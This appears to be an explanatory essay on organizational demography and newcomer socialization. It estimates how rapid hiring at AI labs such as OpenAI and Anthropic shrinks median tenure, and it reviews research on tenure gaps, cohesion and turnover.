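# Organizational demography and how newcomer cohorts change a firm's norms

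## What organizational demography and socialization research study

Organizational demography is the study of how the composition of a workforce, especially how long employees have worked there, affects the organization. Socialization research is the study of how newcomers to an organization learn the norms, knowledge and conduct their role requires. The two fields developed separately, the first from population sociology and the second from fieldwork on people starting new jobs, but both are relevant to a problem that fast-growing firms have.

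A hypothetical software firm of 100 people has an unwritten rule that anyone, however junior, may stop a launch by raising a concern. People know the rule because they have seen a launch stop. Over the next year the firm doubles its staff, as AI labs roughly do, and a few of the original 100 leave, so most employees joined after the rule arose. In November, an engineer who arrived in March has doubts about a launch. Does the engineer speak up, and if so, does the launch still stop?

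### Norms, written rules and advertised values

An informal norm is an unwritten rule of conduct that members expect one another to follow. Members enforce it through approval or disapproval, which distinguishes it from a habit. If most engineers eat lunch at noon but nobody minds when a colleague eats at two, eating at noon is a habit. The launch rule is a norm if colleagues thank the person who raised the concern and think less of a manager who dismisses it.

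Written rules work differently from norms. A newcomer can read a launch checklist on the first day, and a manager can discipline someone who skips a step, whatever the rest of the team thinks. A written rule can also conflict with a norm. For example, a workplace may have an official form for reporting problems and a shared understanding that sensible people don't fill it in. Executives write advertised values, such as "safety first" on a recruitment page, for outsiders. A job applicant can learn little about the norm from them before seeing how colleagues treat someone who delays a launch.

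The psychologist Edgar Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, similarly distinguished three levels of a culture. Artifacts are what a visitor notices, such as the office layout, the dress code and published statements of philosophy. Values and norms are what members can describe when asked. Underlying assumptions are what members take for granted, usually without being aware of it.

Schein also described how a norm can form in a few minutes. In a training group, a member attacks the leader. The leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the offender apologizes. Everyone present learns that members of this group do not attack the leader. If the same thing happens again, the norm may become a belief and eventually an assumption. The launch rule could have started the same way, when a junior engineer objected, the head of product postponed the launch in front of the whole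 team, and nobody complained. The people in the room learned the rule from the event, while people who joined later have only heard the story, until another launch comes into question.

A written statement is therefore a weak substitute for the event. In Schein's account, leaders embed a culture mainly through what they pay attention to, how they react in a crisis, and whom they hire, reward and promote. Schein classed formal statements of philosophy as secondary means, which only reinforce the primary ones.

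Culture is a broader idea than norm. Schein defines it as a pattern of assumptions that a group developed while coping with its problems, found to work, and therefore teaches to new members as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. A culture can form only if the group has had enough stability and common history, and Schein expected some organizations with frequent turnover to have no overarching culture at all. A young firm may therefore not have one norm for its newcomers to inherit. The launch rule, for example, might belong to a single team of twelve.

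### Cohorts and the replacement of people

Tenure is the time a person has worked at the organization, and the tenure distribution is the share of the workforce with each length of service. A cohort is a group of people who went through the same event at about the same time. In demography that event is usually birth, but Carter points out in *Cohorts* that demographers also define cohorts by marriage, schooling (a graduating class, for example), or migration. In an organization the event is hiring, so a cohort is the set of people who joined in the same period.

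The idea that cohorts matter for social change is much older than its application to firms. In *The Sociological Problem of Generations* (1928, reprinted 2009), Karl Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lives forever and none follows it. Its members would not need to hand anything down. In real societies, new participants keep arriving and old ones keep disappearing, so members must continually pass on what they have accumulated to people who meet it for the first time. Mannheim called this meeting "fresh contact". Newcomers relate to a practice differently from the people who built it and keep only some of it, so part of the heritage is lost. Mannheim thought this loss was useful because it lets a society drop what no longer serves it and take up things its older members would not have tried.

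In Mannheim's account of remembering, past experience matters only insofar as people reproduce it in the present, either by consciously following a model or by continuing patterns that nobody has spelled out. People tend to start reflecting on these unspoken patterns when changed circumstances make them a problem. Veterans of the software firm, for example, might follow the launch rule for years without putting it into words, and first notice it when a new manager ships a product despite an objection.

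The analogy between a society and a firm is imperfect, partly because of a distinction Mannheim himself made. He separated the fresh contact of a new generation from that of a person who moves between groups, such as an emigrant or a peasant who moves to a town. He thought generational contact was potentially much more radical, because the change of attitude takes place in a different person who is literally beginning a new life. A new employee is closer to the emigrant, whose outlook changes on arrival, sometimes strikingly, but who already had one. A growing firm also differs from Mannheim's society because it can take in a great many new people while hardly any of the old ones leave.

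In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985), the demographer Norman Ryder proposed that researchers study social change by comparing cohorts. He described society as persisting through "demographic metabolism", the continual replacement of its mortal members. Each year's births may threaten a society's stability, but they also give it an opportunity to transform itself. Successive cohorts differ because the content of schooling changes, peers socialize one another, and each cohort lives through a different span of history.

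This approach distinguishes between people changing their minds and a change in who is present. Suppose that 90 of the firm's 100 original staff accept the launch rule, which lets a junior colleague stop a launch. The firm then hires another 100 people, only 30 of whom already think a junior colleague should have that power, and nobody leaves. Support for the rule is now 120 out of 200, or 60 percent, a fall of 30 percentage points even though nobody has changed their mind.

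### Pfeffer's argument about length of service

Two firms with the same average tenure can be very different places to work. In one, everybody joined about five years ago, while in the other, half the staff joined nine years ago and half last year. Both average five years, but only the second has two groups who learned the job at different times, from different people, and possibly with different ideas of how a launch should go.

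Jeffrey Pfeffer, an organizational theorist at Stanford, made the study of such differences a field in his 1983 essay "Organizational demography". Researchers had long related workers' characteristics to their attitudes and behavior, asking, for instance, whether older employees were more committed. According to Bacharach and Tolbert (1992), in *Introduction to the Demography Volume*, before the 1970s such work virtually ignored the make-up of the group around the worker. They credit Pfeffer, Rosabeth Moss Kanter and Shelby Stewman with recognizing that the distribution of a characteristic often determines its effect. Wagner, Pfeffer and O'Reilly later wrote, in a paper quoted by Ojha (2000) in *Organizational Demography*, that "the proportion or composition of the organizational unit" affects people's attitudes and performance, rather than the individual's sex or race as such. In his 1983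 essay, Pfeffer applied the same reasoning to length of service.

It predicted that the tenure distribution would shape several outcomes, including turnover and conflict. In rough outline, the reasoning is that people who arrive together get to know one another and come to see the work alike. Someone separated from the main cohorts by a gap of several years has fewer such ties, and so less reason to stay. The same gaps can produce conflict, because large cohorts with different training and different memories of the firm have something to disagree about, and each has enough members to press its case.

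Length of service also affects how managers control staff. Managers can leave much unsaid when most employees have served for years and share an understanding of how to act, but have to rely more on written procedures and supervision when most are new. Executives at the software firm might therefore write the launch rule down, rather than leave it to survive or disappear as an unwritten norm. Its content might then stay the same while managers take over enforcement from colleagues.

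Succession depends on who is available. A firm that stopped hiring for a decade will have few mid-tenure employees when its senior staff retire, so it will probably have to promote someone early or hire an outsider. But if a firm has a single very large cohort, its members fill the senior posts and block promotions for people hired after them.

Organizational demography appealed to researchers partly because personnel records include hiring dates, whereas trust and shared understanding are hard to measure. But tenure can enter an analysis in several ways, and Ojha, building on a scheme by Bacharach and Bamberger, sorts studies by which of them they use. For example, an engineer might have two years of service, the department's average might also be two years, and the engineer might be one of only five people in a department of fifty who have been there that long. Pfeffer's argument relies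 mostly on the third kind of fact, which relates a person to the people around them.

The approach has two weaknesses that matter for norms. First, the direction of cause can be unclear. Ojha cites a framework by Mittman in which entry, internal moves and exit produce an organization's composition. All three can depend on the culture. If people who dislike the launch rule quit early, the rule will have shaped the tenure distribution, but a researcher who finds the two together may conclude that the tenure distribution shaped the rule. Second, the mechanism is missing. Bacharach and Tolbert complained that researchers too often left unspecified the small-scale processes behind the large-scale patterns, and they argued that demographic facts set constraints which people must still turn into action. A newcomer share of 50 percent (newcomers as a fraction of everyone employed at a given date)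 can stop a launch only through what people say or leave unsaid and how others react.

### Schein, Van Maanen and the study of entry

Socialization researchers started from those reactions. In a 1968 talk, published in MIT Sloan Management Review as *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, Schein traced his interest to studies of civilian and military prisoners held by the Communists during the Korean War. He thought he could see parallels between the indoctrination of those prisoners and some of what American corporations did to graduates in their first jobs. The comparison is limited, since a graduate can resign, but it led Schein to ask what attitudes and values students have when they leave school and what happens to them in the first few years of work. He followed several panels of MIT Sloan School graduates into their early careers, and was writing about the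 subject by 1963, in *Organizational socialization in the early career of industrial managers*.

In *Police Socialization*, John Van Maanen (1972) defined organizational socialization as the process by which a member learns the behaviors and supporting attitudes needed to take part in an organization. He studied a large city police force, which he gave the invented name Union City, between April 1970 and January 1971. Recruits spent twelve weeks in an academy with harsh discipline and detailed regimentation, then six weeks on the street with an experienced patrolman, the Field Training Officer, before they got a permanent partner. Van Maanen gave 136 recruits in four academy classes questionnaires on motivation, commitment and satisfaction, and repeated them monthly to follow the same people from classroom to street. For comparison, he surveyed officers who had served for two years. He also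 asked sergeants to rate the recruits' performance.

Van Maanen deliberately paired managers with police, and his list of publications (2022) includes a 1976 piece titled "Rookie cops and rookie managers". Both groups enter an established organization and have to work out what people there expect of them. Van Maanen and Schein (1977) gave a general account in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a working paper that they published in 1979. They defined socialization as the process by which a person acquires the social knowledge and skills needed to take on an organizational role. They described six paired tactics for structuring a newcomer's entry, such as training people in groups or one at a time, and argued that the choice of tactics affects whether newcomers take over a role as they find it or change it. Later researchers have kept the core of this definition. *New Horizons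 for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, a recent review and meta-analysis, treats socialization as the process through which newcomers learn what they need to adapt to a new role.

### Two opposed expectations

Socialization research alone would lead us to expect the newcomers at the software firm to conform. Van Maanen argued that an organization is most persuasive during the breaking-in period, when the individual has few or no guidelines for how to behave. New engineers do not know which objections colleagues will welcome and which will mark them as difficult. They depend on veterans for information, help and favorable comments at review time, so they watch what veterans do and copy it. In the example above, support for the launch rule falls to 60 percent on the day the newcomers arrive, then climbs back toward 90 percent as they learn.

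Someone who focuses on cohorts will be less sure that support for the norm will recover. A norm needs people to enforce it, and after the intake, half the people in a typical meeting have never seen a launch stopped. Suppose a manager overrides a concern and nobody speaks up. The veterans may be quiet because they are shocked, and the newcomers because they see nothing odd. By Schein's own account of how norms form, that silence starts a new norm that concerns do not stop launches. Veterans who see that only they object may give up, and support for the old norm then slides from 60 percent toward the newcomers' initial 30 percent.

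Schein held a version of both views. He wrote that socialization preserves a culture, but that new members also bring in beliefs and assumptions that influence the existing ones. He added that groups do not easily give up basic assumptions merely because new members contradict them. In his view, training recruits as a group can produce a loyal cohort, or a disloyal one if the recruits develop their own norms against those of the organization. Together these statements allow almost any outcome, so the disagreement has to be about how many people arrive, how fast they arrive, and how firmly they hold the views they come with.

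The conformity argument is weakest on the last of these. Van Maanen wrote that the part of a recruit's mental world that corresponds to the new role starts out blank. That is plausible for his typical recruit, a 24-year-old whose earlier jobs had mostly been in other lines of work, but much less so for an engineer who has spent eight years at a large technology company, sat through dozens of launches, and formed settled views about who may stop one. The engineer may be just as uncertain about the new firm, but can fall back on those views.

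The other difficulty is the number of newcomers. Both sides are extrapolating, because neither Van Maanen nor Mannheim was describing a group in which adults with previous careers became the majority within a year. Union City employed well over 1,000 uniformed officers, so Van Maanen's 136 recruits were fewer than one in seven, and the department could send each of them out with an experienced patrolman. Mannheim's newcomers were more numerous in the long run, but they arrived continuously, as infants, and grew up among their elders.

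## How hiring speed sets the share of newcomers

Whether newcomers become a majority within a year depends on how fast headcount grows and how many existing employees leave.

### One year of growth

A firm starts the year with N people. Its headcount grows by a fraction g, so it ends the year with N(1 + g). Attrition is the fraction of staff who leave in a year. If a is that fraction among the opening staff, N(1 − a) of them are still there in December. Everyone else joined during the year, which makes N(1 + g) − N(1 − a) = N(g + a) newcomers. Dividing by the closing headcount gives:

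newcomer share = (g + a)/(1 + g)

If a firm of 1,000 doubles in size with 10 percent attrition, 100 people leave and 900 stay. The firm has to hire 1,100 people to reach 2,000, so newcomers make up 55 percent of its staff.

Newcomers outnumber veterans when g + a exceeds 1 − a, or when g + 2a exceeds 1, where g is growth and a is attrition, each as a share of starting headcount. Attrition counts twice because each departure removes a veteran and each replacement adds a newcomer. A firm that doubles in size therefore has a newcomer majority if even one veteran leaves. With 10 percent attrition, 80 percent growth produces an even split.

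The table gives the newcomer share, in percent, for other rates of growth.

| Growth in the year | No attrition | 10 percent attrition | 20 percent attrition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 percent | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 25 percent | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| 50 percent | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| 100 percent (doubling) | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 200 percent (tripling) | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| 300 percent | 75 | 78 | 80 |

The faster a firm grows, the less attrition affects its share of newcomers. Each extra percentage point of attrition adds a full point to the newcomer share in a firm of constant size, half a point in one that doubles, and a third of a point in one that triples. This makes it easier to estimate the newcomer share at fast-growing AI labs, whose headcounts occasionally become public but whose attrition rarely does, because a wrong guess about attrition won't change the estimate much.

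### Tenure under steady growth

To get the whole tenure distribution, we also need to know when in the year people arrived. The simplest assumption is that headcount grows continuously at a rate r and that people leave at a constant rate q, however long they have served. Then t years ago the firm was exp(−rt) times its present size, and a fraction exp(−qt) of the people who were there then remain. Multiplying the two gives the share of today's staff with at least t years of service, so the share with less than t years is:

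1 − exp(−(r + q)t)

Setting this to one half gives:

median tenure = ln 2/(r + q)

Doubling in a year means r = ln 2, or about 0.69, and losing 10 percent of staff a year means q = −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The median is then 0.87 years, a little over ten months. It would be 16 months with 50 percent growth and about seven months with tripling. Setting t to one year in the doubling firm gives the 55 percent found above.

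Long service quickly becomes rare. If the firm keeps doubling each year with the same attrition rate, 45 percent of staff have been there at least one year, 20 percent at least two years and 9 percent at least three.

Under the same assumptions, mean tenure is 1/(r + q), which is 1.44 times the median because a few long-serving people pull the mean up. In the doubling firm, the mean is 15 months and the median is 10. News reports sometimes quote the mean and sometimes the median, which can make the difference in tenure between two labs look larger than it is.

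If nobody has ever left a firm, its median tenure is the time since the firm was half its present size, even if growth was uneven. Departures make the true median shorter than this estimate.

### What breaks the assumptions

Real firms often hire in bursts. The newcomer share is 55 percent whether the firm of 1,000 hires all 1,100 of its newcomers in January or in November. But by December, the January hires would have nearly a year of experience, while the November hires would have only a few weeks.

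Anthropic had a burst of this kind. According to Contrary Research, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from roughly 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring. At the end of that burst, at least 68 percent of staff had been there for less than a year. If the company had then stopped hiring for six months, nearly everyone would have gained half a year of tenure, but a formula based on the average growth rate would not have reflected this change.

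Newcomers who quit within the year don't affect the one-year formula, which only counts who is present in December, but they do increase the number of people the firm has to hire. In the steady-growth version of the example, the firm hires about 1,150 people rather than 1,100, and some 50 of them have left by the end of the year. Using a published attrition rate in the formula can overstate how many veterans have left, because companies commonly count all departures, including those of people who joined in the same year. The steady-growth formula also assumes that a person is as likely to quit in the third month as in the third year. If most departures happen early, more long-serving people remain than the formula implies.

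### OpenAI

*Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) relates that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year or so that Calvin French-Owen worked there, which put French-Owen in "the top 30% by tenure". Only the remaining members of the original 1,000 had been there longer. If 10 percent of them had left, the other 900 would make up 30 percent of the 3,000 employees, which matches French-Owen's figure.

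The match is good, but the test is weak because all three figures are round and the answer would be 33 percent with no attrition. The remark rules out little beyond very heavy attrition among the original staff.

Average tenure provides a second check on the steady-growth formula. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts it at around 16 months for US-based staff, at a time when OpenAI employed roughly 4,500 people. The formula is less accurate here, since growth from 1,000 employees in about mid-2024 to 4,500 in March 2026, with 10 percent attrition, implies a mean of only 12 months.

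The likely reason is that growth was not steady. OpenAI tripled in the first year of that period and grew by half in the next eight months or so, and it already had employees with several years of service. Counting people directly works better. About 1,500 had joined in the last eight months and had an average tenure of four months. Another 2,000 had joined in the year before that and averaged perhaps 14 months. For the overall mean to be 16 months, the remaining 1,000 must have averaged a little over three years. That is plausible because The Information reported that OpenAI already had 375 employees in February 2023. The calculation leaves out attrition and treats US staff as typical, so it shows only that the reported average is compatible with the headcounts. By the half-size shortcut, median tenure at OpenAI was then at most about a year.

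OpenAI aimed to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed people and was relayed by Tetley (2026) in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connected the plan to a push to sell AI products to businesses. Reaching the target would take about 12 new people a day, according to Business Chief. That figure divides the 3,500 added employees by the roughly 285 days then left in the year, including weekends, and doesn't count hires to replace people who quit.

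If OpenAI grows from 4,500 employees in March 2026 to its planned 8,000 in December, at least 44 percent of its December staff will have joined since March. Including replacements for people who leave and those hired between January and March probably brings the newcomer share to a little over half. The March figure appears to be the latest reported headcount.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are better because the company had to disclose its headcount when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing gave 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. *How Anthropic grew* (Garfinkle, 2025) had put the number at about 2,300 ten months earlier. Even if nobody left, about 3,000 of the 5,300, or 57 percent, had joined in those ten months. Before the company more than doubled in size, its president, Daniela Amodei, was already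 describing herself in Garfinkle's article as the leader who had been "most skeptical and scared" of the rate of growth.

More than half the staff had under ten months of service, so median tenure was also under ten months. If growth was steady between the two dates, the median was about eight months with no attrition, or seven and a half with 10 percent attrition. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated roughly nine months. Kedrosky, an outsider, worked from the company's young age and rapid growth, so the estimate is much the same calculation with slightly different inputs rather than independent evidence. Checking these figures would require the hiring dates in Anthropic's personnel records.

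Anthropic had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least 82 percent of its 5,300 employees in September 2026 had therefore joined in the preceding 21 months. Headcount grew about 2.7-fold a year over that period, so "doubling every year" understates the company's growth.

The next table lists the two labs' intervals and 2023 figures from The Information, which also cover Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. The shares in the last column are calculated as if nobody had left, so the true shares are higher.

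| Lab | Period | Headcount | Joined in the period, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023 | 85 to 300 | 72 percent |
| OpenAI | 2023, from February | 375 to 770 | 51 percent |
| Cohere | 2023 | 150 to 275 | 45 percent |
| OpenAI | about mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 67 percent |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 940 to 2,300 | 59 percent |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to September 2026 | 2,300 to 5,300 | 57 percent |
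| OpenAI (plan) | March to December 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 44 percent |

### How far to trust the headcounts

The 2023 row for Anthropic shows how widely headcount estimates can differ. The Information counted 300 employees that year, Garfinkle gives around 500 for late 2023, and *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, an estimate by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, gives 617. Counting in different months may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The lowest number fits best with Dario Amodei's account of growing from about 300 to 950.

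The research group Epoch AI also cautions that a staff count reported on one day may have been obtained months earlier. If Anthropic's 2,300 was already out of date in December 2025, then the 57 percent joined over more than ten months, and Kedrosky's nine months is more plausible. However, the company tripled in the past year, according to an internal Anthropic study summarized in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Tripling implies a newcomer share of at least 67 percent and, if growth was steady, a median tenure of under eight months. For Anthropic in autumn 2026, a newcomer share of about two thirds and a median tenure of seven to nine months seem like reasonable estimates.

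Tenure figures for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI unit are much harder to find, and the available headcounts don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic still had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind. But Epoch AI counts Google's AI staff by division, and notes that this count is not directly comparable with the headcount of a company that only does AI. Google formed the division by merging DeepMind with another of its research groups, Google Brain. It is unclear whether someone who had spent eight years at Google Brain was a newcomer to Google DeepMind, because they had the same employer but many new colleagues and customs. The same question arises whenever Meta moves an employee into its AI unit from another part of the company.

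It is difficult to decide who counts as staff at xAI. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 xAI openings for people to produce or label training data, work that other labs tend to outsource, in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Including these workers could change both the headcount and the tenure distribution.

The same number of hires makes up a larger share of a firm that started smaller. Three thousand net hires made up 57 percent of Anthropic, but they would make up a third of the staff at a lab that had started with 6,000 people.

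### Teams and levels inside a company

A firm's overall newcomer share can be accurate even when few of its teams have a share close to it. This can happen in the earlier example of a firm that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people with 10 percent attrition in every team, if the teams grow at different speeds.

| Team | Headcount | Newcomers at year end | Newcomer share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 400 to 480 | 120 | 25 percent |
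| Sales | 100 to 500 | 410 | 82 percent |
| Everyone else | 500 to 1,020 | 570 | 56 percent |
| Whole firm | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,100 | 55 percent |

A researcher in this firm works mostly with people who have been there for years, while a salesperson may struggle to find such a colleague. The relevant share of newcomers is therefore 25 percent for norms about how to run experiments and 82 percent for norms about what to promise customers. For a launch, which involves everybody, the share depends on who takes part in each discussion.

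The labs' hiring does seem uneven in this way. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings, up from 17 percent a year before, and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 18 percent. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Openings are a poor guide to the number of hires, however, because a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. Working out a team's newcomer share also requires its current size, which a careers page doesn't give. Newcomers are probably more concentrated in sales than in research, but the size of the difference can't be worked out from these figures.

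Newcomers can also be concentrated at particular levels of seniority. In the internal study mentioned above, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. According to Wallstreetcn, junior people fell from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. A typical technical newcomer therefore has years of experience elsewhere and may outrank colleagues with longer service.

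### What else changes the mix

A firm's growth and attrition can also depend on other firms in its industry. In *The Demographic Metabolism of Organizations* (1995), whose title borrows Ryder's phrase, the sociologist Heather Haveman studied how foundings, failures and mergers affected managers' tenure in California's savings and loan industry. These events create and destroy jobs, and so move people between employers. A new firm needs experienced managers and hires some from existing firms, which then have to fill the vacancies, perhaps by hiring from a third firm. A company can therefore end up with more newcomers because of something a competitor did, without having decided to grow.

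A new rival raises *a* in the formula. When AI researchers leave a lab to start another, the old lab replaces these veterans with newcomers, even if its headcount stays flat. The failure of another firm affects the share of newcomers through hiring instead, because many experienced people start looking for jobs at once.

Mergers and acquisitions make the share of newcomers harder to interpret. Tetley reports that OpenAI bought several startups in 2025 and agreed to buy more in March 2026, among them Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI agents. Staff who arrive this way count as recent hires in the tenure distribution, but they already know one another and may have worked together for years.

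Going public could also raise the share of newcomers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Kedrosky has argued, according to EconoTimes, that earlier employees may be in a very different financial position from recent ones, who have stock at much higher prices. Those who can afford to stop working may leave, and at Anthropic they would mostly be veterans. If attrition among people employed at the start of the year rose from 10 to 30 percent while the company doubled in size, the newcomer share at the end of the year would be 65 percent instead of 55. There is no evidence yet that this is happening.

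AI may push in the opposite direction by reducing the need to hire. Wallstreetcn reports that in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of their use of AI. Anthropic still hired fast enough to triple its headcount in a year. If the effect grows, newcomer shares at the labs could fall sharply even as the labs do more work. A lab that stopped growing and only replaced the 10 percent of staff who left each year would have a newcomer share of 10 percent a year later.

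## What gaps in tenure do to cohesion and turnover

Firms with the same share of newcomers can differ in how well newcomers and veterans get along. Pfeffer expected gaps in tenure between cohorts to cause conflict and departures. Most tests have looked at departures, because companies keep records of who quits but not of how employees socialize.

### From joining dates to departures

The proposed causal chain begins when people join a firm together. They go through the same training and find it easier to ask each other basic questions than to ask the boss. A year later they know one another well and have shared what they've learned about how the firm works. People who joined six years earlier did the same, but with different colleagues and probably in a smaller firm.

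When a firm hires a few people every year, someone with three years of service knows both the long-serving staff and the newcomers and can explain one group to the other. A gap in hiring leaves the two groups without that intermediary. Each group talks mostly among itself, so misunderstandings last longer. An argument over whether a junior engineer should have held up a launch can then turn into an argument between old and new staff, and eventually some people become frustrated enough to leave.

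Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991), in *Some Differences Make a Difference*, base the first steps of their argument on a well-established finding in psychology that people tend to like those who resemble them. Conflict can make a person want to leave, but it can also make colleagues want that person gone, so the researchers counted dismissals as well as resignations. They also suggested two ways a mixed group might lose members. Those who differ from the rest may leave because they never fit in, or the mixture may make everyone slightly less attached to the group, so that anyone might leave.

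The effect on norms depends a good deal on who leaves. If people whose tenure differs most from their teammates' leave, a team of two veterans and ten newcomers will tend to lose the veterans and whatever they remember. If everyone is equally likely to leave, most departures will be newcomers because there are more of them.

### The founding studies

Bruce McCain, Charles O'Reilly and Pfeffer published one of the first tests in 1983, using the academic departments of a university. They were interested in departments with one dominant cohort or with gaps between cohorts. Faculty members were more likely to leave when the gaps were larger, according to Sørensen's summary in *The Use and Misuse of the Coefficient of Variation*.

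A year later, Wagner, Pfeffer and O'Reilly followed 599 top managers at 31 Fortune 500 companies from 1976 to 1980. They calculated how far apart the managers were in age and date of entry, and found that teams lost a larger share of their members where these distances varied more. Teams at financially weaker companies also lost more members. Individually, the managers most likely to leave were older or differed in age from their colleagues. The study is often cited for the effect of tenure gaps, but its group measure combined tenure with age, and its individual result was about age.

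Unlike those two studies, *Work Group Demography, Social Integration, and Turnover* (O'Reilly, Caldwell and Barnett, 1989) measured how well people got along, using 79 respondents in 20 work groups at a chain of convenience stores. Its measure was social integration, which *Beyond Relational Demography* (Harrison, Price and Bell, 1998) describes as the degree to which members feel linked to one another and drawn to working together toward a common goal. Groups with more varied tenure were less integrated, and less integrated groups lost more people. The members who left also tended to be the most distant from the rest, which favors the odd-one-out explanation.

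This is the best early evidence that gaps in tenure affect turnover through social integration, but it is limited. The groups had about four respondents each, and the result held only for the integration of the group as a whole. A person's own sense of being integrated did not explain who left. Differences in age affected turnover, but not through integration, so some other process must have been at work.

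Jackson and colleagues studied a larger sample, the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies. They recorded seven attributes of the 625 executives who were on those teams in 1985, including age, tenure, education and experience outside banking, and checked who was still there in 1988. About a third of the average team had left. Together, the spreads in the seven attributes accounted for 22 percent of the variation in turnover between teams. Most of that came from spread in age and in outside experience. Spread in tenure contributed nothing, and its correlation with turnover was only 0.02.

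One possible reason is that these executives had served their banks for 16 years on average. People with 12 and 20 years of tenure have both long since learned how the bank operates, so the gap between them may not matter much, while a gap between one year and nine might. The result could also mean that where people come from matters more than when they arrived, and that tenure gaps predicted turnover elsewhere because people who differ in one often differ in the other.

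Jackson and colleagues also found that banks that filled top posts from within had teams whose members were more alike in age, field of study, outside experience and military service. The average bank recruited 43 percent of its new team members internally. A firm that doubles every year can promote from within far less at most levels, because the people it would promote don't work there yet. It will therefore usually acquire a wide mix of backgrounds as well as tenures.

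### Measuring the spread

Researchers in this field mostly rely on two measures. Tenure distance describes one person's position in a group. For person *i* in a group of *n* people, it is

distance = √[Σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)²/(n − 1)]

where sᵢ is that person's length of service and sⱼ is each colleague's in turn. In other words, take the difference between the person and each colleague, square it, average the squares and take the square root. The coefficient of variation describes the whole group, and is the standard deviation of tenure divided by the mean.

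Suppose a team has four engineers with one year of service and one with six. The mean and standard deviation are both two years, so the coefficient of variation is 1. The veteran differs from every colleague by five years and so has a distance of 5, and each newcomer has a distance of 2.5. The table compares this team with itself four years later, if nobody joins or leaves, and with a team with the proportions reversed.

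| Years of service | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Distance of the odd one out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 5 |

The coefficient falls by two thirds in four years, although the gaps in tenure between the five people haven't changed. The fall would make sense if a five-year gap matters less after everyone has worked together for a while, but Sørensen argues that researchers should test that hypothesis rather than build it into the measure. The usual justification for the coefficient comes from research on income inequality, where a measure should give the same result in dollars and yen. Tenure is measured in years everywhere, so researchers don't need a measure that works across units.

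Pfeffer's theory predicts that people leave less when average tenure is high, regardless of how widely tenure is spread. The coefficient of variation divides the spread by the average, so a group with low average tenure gets a high coefficient. Its high turnover then looks like an effect of spread even if spread has no effect.

Sørensen showed that this can happen with real data, using the management teams of American television stations between 1953 and 1988. The sample had 7,638 managers, in teams that averaged about nine people and just under four years of service. In the usual analysis, a higher coefficient of variation in tenure was associated with more exits. When Sørensen entered the mean and the standard deviation separately, each additional year of average tenure cut the exit rate by 5 to 6 percent, and the standard deviation had no significant effect.

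In a third analysis, Sørensen let the effect of tenure spread vary with average tenure. Spread mattered more in long-serving teams, whereas the coefficient of variation assumes that it matters less. Sørensen suggested that these teams may have consisted of long-serving managers and a few recent arrivals. On these estimates, spread makes essentially no difference to exits when average tenure is around two years. Television managers are very different from AI researchers, but the finding gives little reason to expect tenure gaps in themselves to make people leave a firm where average tenure is 15 months.

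The coefficient of variation is also nearly useless for fast-growing firms. Under the steady-growth assumptions that gave the 15-month average, the standard deviation of tenure always equals the mean, so the coefficient is 1 at any rate of growth. With 10 percent attrition, a firm that doubles every year and one that grows by 5 percent a year both have a coefficient of 1, although the standard deviation is 15 months in the first and six and a half years in the second.

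The two components also don't show whether there are gaps in tenure, which is what the theory is about. A team of seven that has hired one person a year, with tenures from one to seven years, has a mean of four and a standard deviation of two. A team of eight in which half the members have two years of service and half have six has the same mean and standard deviation, but only this second team has blocs. In the table's first and last rows, the standard deviation and the distances are the same, even though one team has a lone veteran among newcomers and the other has a lone newcomer among veterans. Knowing which norm will survive therefore requires looking at the tenures themselves.

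### Looking inside the black box

In *The Black Box of Organizational Demography*, Lawrence (1997) objected to the theory behind the measures. Researchers typically measured a demographic fact and an outcome, then explained the connection by communication and conflict that they had not measured. Lawrence tried to spell out what such explanations would require and found that the same simple account could stand for several theories that cannot all be true. Lawrence also found only weak support for these theories in earlier research.

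A team with a wide spread of tenure may lose people because its members argue, or because they avoid one another and never form ties worth staying for. A manager would see shouting in the first case and silence in the second. A newcomer would hear veterans defend the launch rule only in the team that argues.

Pelled, Eisenhardt and Xin (1999), in *Exploring the Black Box*, point to two of the few studies of diversity and performance that had measured team processes. One measured how teams set goals and talked to outsiders, and the other measured how integrated top managers were and how often and how informally they communicated. These processes did not fully account for the effect of diversity in either study.

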